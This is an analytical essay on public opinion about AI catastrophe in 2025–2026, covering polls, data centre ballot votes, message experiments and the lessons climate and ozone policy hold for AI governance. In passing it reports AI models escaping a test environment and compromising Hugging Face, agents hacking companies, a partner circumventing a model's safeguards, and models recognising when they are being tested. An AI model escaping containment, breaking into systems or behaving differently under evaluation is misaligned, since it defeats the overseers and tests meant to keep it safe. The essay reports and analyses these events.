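A disaster can change these incentives for a while, because voters suddenly care about the danger. The political scientist John Kingdon called such an opportunity to act a policy window. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, for example, New York City put a lot of money into adapting to climate change, as Mother Jones' *Why Describing Climate Shifts as “Tipping Points” May Backfire* notes.

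New York spent this money to protect itself, which is easier to justify than cutting emissions. A sea wall protects the city that builds it, whatever other cities do. If New York cut its emissions, most of the benefit would go to people elsewhere, and the next hurricane would be just as likely. A disaster may therefore lead a government to prepare for the next one without making it any more willing to pay for a shared effort such as cutting emissions.

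Preparedness competes with disaster relief for public money. Voters are most attentive just after a disaster, when victims need help and relief wins the most votes. A government that responds to those votes may spend that period rebuilding what was there before.

Cases of reform after a disaster are easier to find than evidence of how long governments remain willing to act. The flood insurance records give a rough idea for households, whose extra caution faded within nine years. Politicians may have less time, since the next crisis can push a reform off the agenda long before people forget the flood. Knill and Steinebach found that policy areas in Germany rarely regained their place on the agenda after losing it this way.

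A government can keep a reform going after the window closes if it has already passed a law or created an organisation to carry it out. The Dutch government appointed a commission within three weeks of the North Sea flood of 1953, and the plan for dams and barriers became law in 1958. Engineers completed the last large barrier in 1997, 44 years after the flood. Peters and Hogwood's figures for American federal agencies also support this.

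Disasters also teach people little about where a threshold lies. A flood shows how bad floods can be, but reveals little about how much more warming would melt an ice sheet. In Barrett and Dannenberg's games, uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be did not reduce cooperation, but players failed to prevent it when they did not know how much they had to do.

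## What the public believes about AI catastrophe and how it acts on it

Most of the explanations covered so far predict that people will be calm about a catastrophe from AI. Nobody has lived through one, each year of safe use makes the warnings less convincing, and the number of possible victims is too large to picture. Only the research on dread, which finds that people fear new technologies that seem uncontrollable, predicts alarm. Until 2025 the prediction of calm was roughly right. By the autumn of 2026 most Americans were telling pollsters that AI might threaten humanity, though they still ranked it far below the cost of living as a concern.

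### Before the warnings of September 2026

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of AI researchers and executives, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In April 2023 the pollster YouGov had asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The share was 43% when YouGov (2023) repeated the question that November. It was 36% by late 2024, as MarketingProfs reports, but YouGov (2025) found that concern had risen again since March 2025.

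So the statement, a warning from some of the best-known people in the field, produced no lasting rise in concern, which drifted down afterwards. The statement may not have caused that decline, because ChatGPT was less than five months old when YouGov first asked, and people may have got used to it.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that online searches for "AI extinction" also stayed extremely low through the statement, an open letter calling for a pause and an international summit on AI safety. In a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland), respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Yet in various polls around 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI. Many people were worried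 about AI before 2026, but they did not treat it as a priority.

### The polls of autumn 2026

In early September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Other current and former employees gave similar warnings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the top American AI companies to slow down together, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the idea (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*).

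Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports a survey of 2,064 American adults that the research firm Public First conducted for Politico on September 13–15, while the story was in the headlines. In it, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none. The options had no numbers, so a "moderate" risk may mean 2% to one person and 40% to another. "Moderate" was also the most popular answer, and people who are unsure often pick something in the middle.

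Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The questions are too different to treat this as a rise from YouGov's 36%. Someone can be somewhat concerned that AI could potentially threaten survival without being concerned that it will end the human race.

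Fewer people express concern when the question is stricter. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes a poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos in which 33% of Americans saw a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction. In the same poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. People gave these answers in October, after weeks of headlines about extinction, which fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that such headlines do not make people take present harms less seriously. The polls suggest that about a third of Americans think extinction is a serious prospect, and that another third or so think it is possible enough to worry about.

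It is harder to say how much the September warnings contributed. None of these polls put the same question about extinction to people both before and after them. On broader questions, opinion had soured earlier:

- In April 2025, 44% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. By March 2026 it was 55%, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and at the end of September it was 53%.
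- In late September, 64% of adults said AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, as reported by Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, from a survey of 2,140 people by the polling centre AP-NORC. But Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had already found 63% in February.
- On September 7, before the resignation made news, NBC News (2026) reported that 70% of more than 7,000 adults were more worried than excited about AI.

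Pew also let people answer "not sure", and 16% did, so more than 63% might have said "too quickly" if they had to choose. The warnings may have changed what people worried about, but most of the unease existed before them.

Politico's pollsters asked people in Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany the same questions they asked Americans. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that more than half in every country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

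In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. This fits Gilbert's argument that people respond to threats that have a villain, although people may also have sensible reasons to think misuse is more likely.

### What people say they would support

In the September poll, 86% of Americans backed requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. The wording is meant to include a drawback, but a slowdown is a benefit to the majority who think AI is developing too quickly. The question doesn't mention higher prices, taxes or lost convenience, and in climate surveys the measures that lose support are those that require a personal sacrifice.

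Survey answers about stopping AI development depend heavily on the options offered. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found the highest support.

| Survey | What people were choosing between | Support for a pause or stop |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Whether to support an immediate pause until AI is proven safe | Just under two-thirds |
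| Politico, September 2026 | Pausing to reduce the risks, or continuing for the benefits | 48% (31% would continue) |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Four options, including stopping until safety can be evaluated and slowing down | 30% (47% would slow down) |

Support for a pause fell after the warnings, when we would expect it to have risen, almost certainly because the two later surveys also offered the option of slowing down. When people have that option, more choose it than choose stopping. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026) came to the same conclusion from its own September poll.

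These figures also reflect what people say when a pollster raises the subject. They can help a politician judge what voters would accept from a government, but they don't show whether voters would press for it.

### How AI ranks against other issues

The clearest evidence that people can think an AI catastrophe likely without treating it as a priority is a poll from before the warnings. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of the voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI.

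That leaves only about 2% of voters who both expected extinction and put AI in their top two issues. They make up roughly one in 14 of the 27% who expected extinction. Among the other 73% of voters, about one in 18 put AI in their top two (4% of all voters). The figures are rounded, so there may be no difference between the groups. Voters who thought AI would probably end humanity were hardly any more likely than others to treat it as a leading political issue.

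The September warnings did not put AI at the top of the list. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) gives the results of an AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults on October 8–12, which asked about the most important issues for their vote in the November elections to Congress:

| Issue | Share naming it among the most important |
|---|---|
| The economy | 85% |
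| The cost of living | 84% |
| Health care | 69% |
| The Iran war | 64% |
| Artificial intelligence | 35% |

Nearly two-thirds of people did not name AI, even though they could name it alongside the cost of living and as many other issues as they liked. On election day, about 4 in 10 voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). That leaves at most about 3 in 10 for AI and all other issues.

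Other poll questions make AI look more important to voters. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reports that nearly three-quarters of voters said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supports stricter guardrails for AI. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) cites a poll, published the day after the election, in which more than half of midterm voters said AI and data centres were a major or crucial factor in their vote. That question combined two subjects, so people who voted because of a nearby data centre would also have said yes.

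Voting on grocery prices while expecting extinction is hard to defend in terms of expected loss, but voters may have other reasons for doing it. A vote for Congress is a weak way to influence AI companies if the candidates don't differ much on AI, or if voters don't believe them. Labow reports that 39% of adults trust neither party to do a good job on AI, while 44% trust one party more than the other. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed for the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, brought up the film *Terminator* and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." His main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

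Jain and colleagues suggest that the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly. Jain cites abortion as a precedent. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court did it. The comparison works for job losses, which can hit one industry while there is still time to respond in others. It is less reassuring for a catastrophe, because people would change their minds only after the event they needed to prevent.

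### Using AI while fearing it

People also continue to use AI. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, 72% of American adults have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, and 27% use AI every day.

Using AI while worrying about it is no more hypocritical than driving a car while worrying about the climate, since one person's refusal to use a chatbot would not make the next model any safer. Familiarity has not reassured people, which is surprising because years of safe experience with a danger usually make it less frightening. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans using AI for research rose from 37% to 51%, while the share expecting more harm than good from AI rose by 11 points. In the March survey, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared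 with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. YouGov found a similar gap in late 2024 when it asked about the end of the human race (49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, 36% overall).

People who worry about AI may read more about it, so the gap does not prove that knowledge causes concern. People may also understand that a safe year with a chatbot is little evidence about systems that do not exist yet. Or their experiences with AI may not have been reassuring. Young adults are among the heaviest users, and *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) finds that their concern is rising and that they worry particularly about jobs.

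### The votes on data centres

Americans have acted on one AI issue, the construction and operation of data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centres and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, which has fewer than a thousand residents. Other trackers list slightly more measures, with similar results.

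Many of the measures stop well short of a ban. A common type in the Midwest caps electrical demand, typically at 25 megawatts, and some restrictions last only 180 days. A stricter measure in Kansas puts a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, unless the public votes to reverse it, and at least six places voted to ban construction and halt planned projects, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

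Capital B also reports that 77% of voters rejected data centre development, and that citizens, not elected officials, initiated more than half of the measures. So thousands of people had made some effort before anyone voted. Data Center Resistance, a group that opposes data centres, estimates that tech companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1.

Nearness may be only part of the reason people acted on data centres, which they can see on the edge of town, and not on AI catastrophe, which has no particular location. Data centres differ from catastrophe in several other ways too. Tim Malloy, a polling analyst at Quinnipiac University, did point to nearness, calling "not in my backyard" the voters' message, WSHU reports.

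**Distance explains only part of the opposition to data centres.** About two-thirds of Americans in the ABC News poll opposed building new data centres anywhere in the United States, and even more opposed building them in their own communities. If people minded only data centres near them, far fewer would object to one in another state.

**Energy bills strongly affect support for local data centres.** Asked in March to choose from a list of three reasons, 72% of opponents of a local data centre chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. In a Politico poll included in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37% supported a new data centre nearby. Support fell by more than a third, to 23%, if energy bills would go up by $5 a month, and to 12% if they would go up by $50. But only 28% opposed the data centre before any rise in bills was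 mentioned, far below the 7 in 10 that *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported for Gallup in May, so the levels depend a lot on how pollsters ask.

**Voters could block a data centre by local ballot.** A town that votes against one can keep it out without waiting for any other town, and its residents keep their quiet and their water, much as a town benefits from its own sea wall. Electricity is a partial exception, since a developer who moves to the next county may draw on the same grid and raise the same bills. No ballot measure anywhere let voters decide whether a company may train a more powerful model, and no town could have enforced one.

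Nobody has properly separated these explanations. Doing so would take something like a survey experiment that independently varied distance, cost to residents and their power to decide. On the existing evidence, nearness looks like one cause among several, and it works partly by imposing costs on residents.

The votes are also weak evidence about fear of catastrophe. Opposition to local data centres was already 65% in March, six months before the Anthropic warnings, and was 72% at the end of September. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt* argues that fear of extinction and hostility to data centres are separate forms of opposition to the same industry. The party figures partly support this. Democrats were 30 points more likely than Republicans to oppose a local data centre (85% against 55%), but Harris voters were only 10 points more likely than Trump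 voters to see at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity (70% against 60%). However, the March survey listed no danger from AI itself among the reasons people could choose, so it could not have detected voters who had one in mind.

Some people were clearly thinking of their electricity bills. A survey by Keith Durkin of Ohio Northern University found that 55% of Ohio adults opposed data centres in their communities. Durkin says worries about electricity bills and the grid were as common in cities as in farming areas, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). Ohio passed nearly half of all the restrictions.

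The bans have done little to slow AI so far. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans across the country have delayed three developments totaling 2.3 gigawatts, while the industry expects to bring 38 gigawatts online by 2027. Companies can build elsewhere, and state law often protects projects that already have approval. The votes may have more effect on later projects, and on politicians who have now seen how people vote on data centers.

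### Experiments with warnings

Unlike polls, experiments can test how people respond to different messages. The most direct test of whether the nearness of AI affects people's views is an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, described in UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). In March 2024 they randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI", able to replace workers from software engineers to nurses, to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, with a different year for each group. The fourth read no forecast.

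As a group, people who read any of the three forecasts were modestly more concerned about technology causing unemployment than people who read none. Earlier dates did not make them more concerned than later ones. Taken individually, only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about losing a job, and Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more believable than a date two years away. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025) reports that none of the forecasts changed support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining.

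This is fairly good evidence against a large effect. If the four groups were of equal size, each had 610 people, enough to detect a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations 80% of the time. The finding matches the climate experiments, in which messages about nearness changed beliefs a little and behaviour hardly at all. The result for 2060 is weak evidence, since one significant comparison among several can easily be due to chance.

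The experiment was about jobs, though, and a paragraph about a forecast is a weak intervention. Real events seem to have had a larger effect. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%, and the share of employed people concerned that AI would make their own job obsolete rose from 21% to 30%. As in the experiment, policy views changed much less than expectations. The share who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI rose only 5 points, from 69% to 74%.

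Trippenbach and colleagues tested which messages about the dangers of AI people find most compelling. They surveyed 1,063 Americans on October 20–21, 2025, using 18 short messages, three on each of six themes (children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction). Each participant answered 15 questions, and in each one picked the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

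The jobs theme scored highest, and the children theme scored nearly as high, with the most consistent scores. Existential risk scored lowest overall. It was last or second-to-last of the six themes in most age and voter groups, but ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons for this. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. Their experiment tested none of these reasons. A person could rank the extinction messages last because they are frightening, because they sound like science fiction, or because the person has thought about them and disagrees.

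There are other reasons for caution. The researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public on AI, and they were looking for campaign messages. This shaped the question they asked, though it is no reason to doubt the numbers. Participants had to rank messages against one another, so the test shows only that the jobs messages seemed stronger, not whether the extinction messages moved anyone. It also didn't require anyone to act, for example by signing a petition or telephoning a representative. Each theme had only three messages, so a single bad one could lower its average. The mental health average rose to zero when the researchers left out a message about an AI therapist. The test took place eleven months before the warnings from Anthropic staff, which may have made extinction sound less fanciful.

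Even job loss, the winning theme, may not get people to act. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to them with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Children may be a better subject for a campaign. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot.

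Trippenbach and colleagues hope that campaigns about jobs and children will create demand for policies that also reduce catastrophic risk. The data centre votes are a reason to doubt that this happens by itself. People angry about electricity bills voted for limits on megawatts and got them, but the measures did not require anyone to test an AI model. People angry about chatbots and children may likewise get only age limits.

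Their own paper contains a counterexample to the claim that extinction cannot mobilise people. They count *The Day After*, a 1983 television film that showed a nuclear war, among the films that succeeded in changing public opinion. Their explanation is that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. This is plausible, and it would mean that a danger does not have to be near or likely to mobilise people, as long as they can picture it. The subject of extinction would then not be the obstacle in itself.

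A talk can make a longer case than a one-line message, but a survey of its audience would be weak evidence about the public. Suppose the audience's median estimate of the danger rose from 50% to 70% during a university talk on AI risk. The audience would have chosen to come, and a group that starts at 50% is not much like the general public. They might also give the answer they think the speaker wants. The result would suggest that an argument can persuade people who are already interested in the subject, but not that other people would listen to it.

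### Forecasts that were too slow

If people underestimate anything that grows by repeated doubling, AI should be developing faster than they expected. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, just over half of Americans said it was, and 8% said it was developing more slowly than they had expected.

People's memories of what they expected are unreliable, so written forecasts are a better test. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked its participants about nearer events as well as extinction. One question was whether an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. Both groups of participants thought this very unlikely, with the superforecasters giving it a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both scored high enough for gold.

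Growth bias predicts errors in this direction, but other explanations do too. In Wagenaar and Sagaria's experiments, people only had to continue a series that followed a fixed rule, whereas a forecaster also has to judge whether the growth will last. Someone who sees a 30% chance of a slowdown will reasonably forecast below the trend, and that forecast will be too low whenever the slowdown doesn't come. The Olympiad question also concerned one event, so it counts as a single surprise however many people answered it. If progress had stalled, the same forecasts would have looked sensible. Winning a gold medal is also a yes-or-no outcome, so thinking it unlikely is a different error from underestimating the size of an epidemic.

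To find out how much of forecasters' error comes from growth bias, researchers could show some forecasters the trend as a doubling time and others the same trend as a growth rate, as Schonger and Sele did with infections. If the bias is causing the error, the forecasters shown doubling times should be more accurate.

People who underestimate the pace of AI progress will place any danger from advanced AI too far in the future and think there is more time to prepare than there is. But correcting their forecasts may not change what they want done. In Menon and Zhang's study, telling people that transformative AI was two years away did not change their views on policy.

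## Which lessons from climate change carry over to governing AI

A town can keep out a data centre alone, but controlling the most powerful AI systems takes national governments and probably agreements between them. Some writers look to climate policy for advice on how to achieve this. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, is a useful second comparison because it worked, and countries have stopped making almost all the chemicals it originally covered.

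### Climate change, ozone loss and AI compared

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy part of the layer. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

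| | Climate change | Ozone loss | Catastrophic risk from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Decades to centuries | Decades | Perhaps years, though experts disagree |
| Main actors | Everyone who burns fuel | A small number of chemical companies | A handful of developers and the states that host them |
| Science | Cause settled, severity less certain | Sound theory, with proof for Antarctica only after the treaty | Experts disagree about the probability itself |
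| Early damage | Heatwaves, floods, fires | The hole over Antarctica | AI systems that broke into other companies' computers |
| Reversibility | Much of the warming lasts for centuries | The layer recovers over several decades | None after extinction or permanent loss of control |
| Who gains from delay | Fuel producers and, for a while, most consumers | Producers, until they had substitutes to sell | Developers, their customers, and states that want a lead |

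Governing AI, like protecting the ozone layer, requires agreement among fewer parties than limiting climate change does. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, compares billions of emitters with a few leading AI companies and a dozen or two states, and suggests that AI may therefore be the easier problem. That advantage could shrink if the number of developers grows. The essay quotes researchers at GovAI, an AI policy research centre, who warn that this would make it harder to control what developers build.

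The ozone negotiators had two advantages that AI negotiators lack. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, could expect to sell the replacements, and refrigerators would still work with a new coolant. American officials also estimated that cutting CFCs would prevent so many skin cancers that it would pay off for the United States even if no other country joined in. The United States, the biggest producer, therefore had little reason to wait for other countries. If one AI company stops building larger models, it has no substitute to sell, and its rivals carry on.

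Solar power is now cheaper than coal, but *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a 2023 blog post from Second Thoughts, argues that safe AI will probably never be cheaper than unsafe AI, and suggests that limits on nuclear weapons may be a better model. The post also argues that AI safety will cost next to nothing compared with the trillions needed to rebuild the energy system. That is true of testing models but not of a long pause, which would mean going without whatever the delayed systems could have done, including in medicine.

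Progress on AI safety is also harder to see than progress on climate change. People can measure temperatures and count wind farms, but if safety work prevented an AI catastrophe, they would see only that nothing had happened.

The climate comparison could mislead most about speed. Second Thoughts advises patience on the grounds that the really serious risks lie in the medium and long term. The ozone treaty, a quick success by diplomatic standards, came 13 years after the first warning, and the Paris Agreement came 36 years after the first World Climate Conference. If a serious danger from AI arrived in ten years, a treaty that took as long as either of these would come too late. Climate negotiators could also learn from their failures and meet again, which nobody could do after a permanent loss of control.

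### What prompted action in 2026

The American government and the leading companies took several steps on AI in 2026 while experts still disagreed about the danger. On June 2, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. It told agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. As Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), the order also told the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of how well models can hack, and developers could ask whether an unreleased model qualified.

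The order's focus on hacking suggests that it was a response to abilities AI had already shown. Anthropic had by then limited its Mythos model to selected partners, who were testing its use in cyber defence. Competition with China worked against the order. Trump withdrew an earlier draft hours before a signing ceremony in May, over concerns that it could slow American companies, according to Just Security, a law and policy site. The White House finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

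The government took its most forceful step on June 12, ten days after the order. The Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had just launched. A partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was but shut off access for everyone.

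The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable was available again the next day. The Commerce secretary said the reason was that Anthropic had agreed to detect and fix security risks, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic promised new filters against requests for help with cyberattacks. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* reports that the filters would also catch some innocent coding work, which would go to another model for a few weeks.

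A forecast led to the developers' call for a slowdown, although real incidents came first. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Anthropic disclosed similar incidents. On September 12, four days after the resignation at Anthropic, Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI could coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined Altman and Musk in supporting the call. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles* reports that Amodei also wanted verifiable agreements with China, and tighter limits on chip exports so that American companies could slow down without losing their lead.

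Trump called the fears "a hoax". In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'*, he argued that the government already had enough criminal and regulatory power over AI companies and that more guardrails would help China. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told the companies that if their models scared them, they could slow down without anyone's permission.

Sacks's advice is unsound because a company that slows down alone doesn't protect itself. It loses customers while its rivals build the systems it fears, which is the collective-risk dilemma again. Sacks also pointed out that AI companies face huge liability if their products enable a damaging cyberattack. Liability gives a company reason to prevent harms it could pay for, but much less reason to prevent a harm that would bankrupt it many times over or leave no court in which to sue.

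Sixteen days after first rejecting the call, Trump signed a one-page accord with the heads of the leading AI companies. CNA's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives* lists the measures requested of the companies: internal controls on models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord contains no request to slow down, and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* notes that the change came amid hacks by OpenAI agents, warnings from former employees and the coming elections.

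On December 3 the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports.

In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed going much further. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence, a pause on advanced AI until a new federal agency has written safety rules, and prison terms of up to 20 years. Sanders's office cited the July incidents and a similar one at Meta as reasons for the bill, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, and one of them called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current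 path.

The Los Angeles Times reported in 2026 that Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Democrats won both chambers on November 3 (CNA, *Warm embrace, fragile truce*), but the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in January, and Trump could veto it.

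Of these steps, only the export controls forced a company to do anything, and they came after somebody demonstrated a flaw in a product on sale. Amodei's forecast persuaded rival companies, but Trump dismissed it. Incidents, warnings and an election campaign then came so close together that nobody can say which produced the accord.

### Scientific assessment

One proposal for governing AI is to copy the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has assessed the science for governments since 1988. Its reports gave the negotiators of the Kyoto and Paris agreements a shared account of the evidence, but the world's carbon dioxide emissions have still risen by more than half since 1990.

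The Montreal Protocol connects assessment to decisions more tightly than climate agreements do. Its members must review the controls at least every four years, based on expert reports. A two-thirds majority can then speed up the cuts for chemicals already on the list, which binds every member without a new treaty. In 1990, three years after agreeing to halve CFCs, members decided to eliminate them. Cheap substitutes made that easier, so the procedure doesn't fully explain the decision.

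The *International AI Safety Report* resembles the IPCC's reports more than those of the ozone panels. It summarises evidence and recommends no policies, and no government has to respond to it. But it appears yearly, while a full IPCC assessment takes five years or more. Even a year is a long gap between reports if Amodei's forecast is roughly right.

The podcast guests studied by Koçak and colleagues disagreed about the future. An assessment also cannot settle that kind of dispute, but it can record what both sides accept. *Notes from the other existential risk* describes how the people who wrote two prominent and conflicting AI scenarios met and found that they agreed on a good deal. The essay suggests looking for preparations that would be useful whichever scenario is right.

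### Thresholds agreed in advance

Climate policy has targets, but hardly any of them trigger a set response. The limit of 1.5°C of warming gave campaigners something to hold governments to. According to *Notes from the other existential risk*, many people also came to see it as a cliff edge, and when 2024 became the first full year above it, campaigners had to explain that all was not lost. *Second Thoughts* makes the related point that nobody knows how capable AI would have to be for people to lose control of it, so any limit will be arbitrary.

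An arbitrary limit can still work if there is a penalty for breaking it. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game with the most uncertain threshold, an extra €1 chip was worth only €0.20 to the player who contributed it, and cooperation collapsed. If the group had fined players €0.90 for each chip they fell short of an agreed number, withholding a chip would have saved €1 but cost €1.10, the fine plus the lost €0.20. Players would have done better to contribute, even without knowing the threshold.

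The events of 2026 show what happens without such a limit. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports criticism that the June withdrawal was arbitrary and came after the fact. It also suggests that the real motive was a quarrel between Anthropic and the administration over military use of Claude. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog describes export-control law as a strained basis for the withdrawal. The export-control category that would have covered a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, came from a rule the Trump administration had rescinded in 2025. A published threshold would have made it easier to tell whether the administration was acting out of caution or retaliation.

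OpenAI came closer to the proposal in September, when it held back its Astra 6.1 model because the model fell short of safety standards in internal tests (Hürriyet Daily News, *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*, 2026). But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results. The auditors in the White House accord will check whether a company's controls work as intended, not whether they are strict enough. Bengio and colleagues also warn that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so a good result may not show how a model behaves in use.

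The threshold also has to be clear. The Sanders and Casar bill defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Read literally, this wording might cover systems that millions of people already use.

### Present harms and shared concern

*Notes from the other existential risk* argues that climate campaigners lost years by talking about global stakes when people cared about heat in their children's schools. It says AI campaigners are doing the same, and cites a survey by Anthropic in which 64% named job loss as a concern and 27% named AI that acts against people's wishes. Trippenbach and colleagues make a political case for starting with everyday harms. They argue that elites and institutions mostly decide issues few voters care about, and that the technology lobby is strong.

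The evidence from climate messages and data centre votes suggests that people act on a nearby harm by fixing that harm. The remedy therefore has to reduce the risk of a catastrophe as well. Age limits on chatbots would do nothing to stop a model from escaping its developer's control. A control that stops a model from breaking into other companies' systems, which the accord calls for, protects businesses now and would matter more with a more capable model.

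Telling people how many others share their concern did little in the climate experiments, but it may influence politicians more. Eastland links Trump's new willingness to discuss safety to the coming elections, since most voters preferred candidates who back stricter guardrails. Companies may respond too, since Amodei's rivals endorsed a joint slowdown within days of the proposal. But those endorsements required no sacrifice, and players in Barrett and Dannenberg's games broke such promises when the threshold was uncertain.

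### Rules that outlast public worry

Interest in a problem usually fades, so rules have to keep working when few people are thinking about it. Executive orders are easy to undo. Trump rescinded AI requirements from the Biden administration, then built what Axios' *AI+ Government* describes as case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the administration's testing framework is voluntary in name only, but a later president could end it with a signature.

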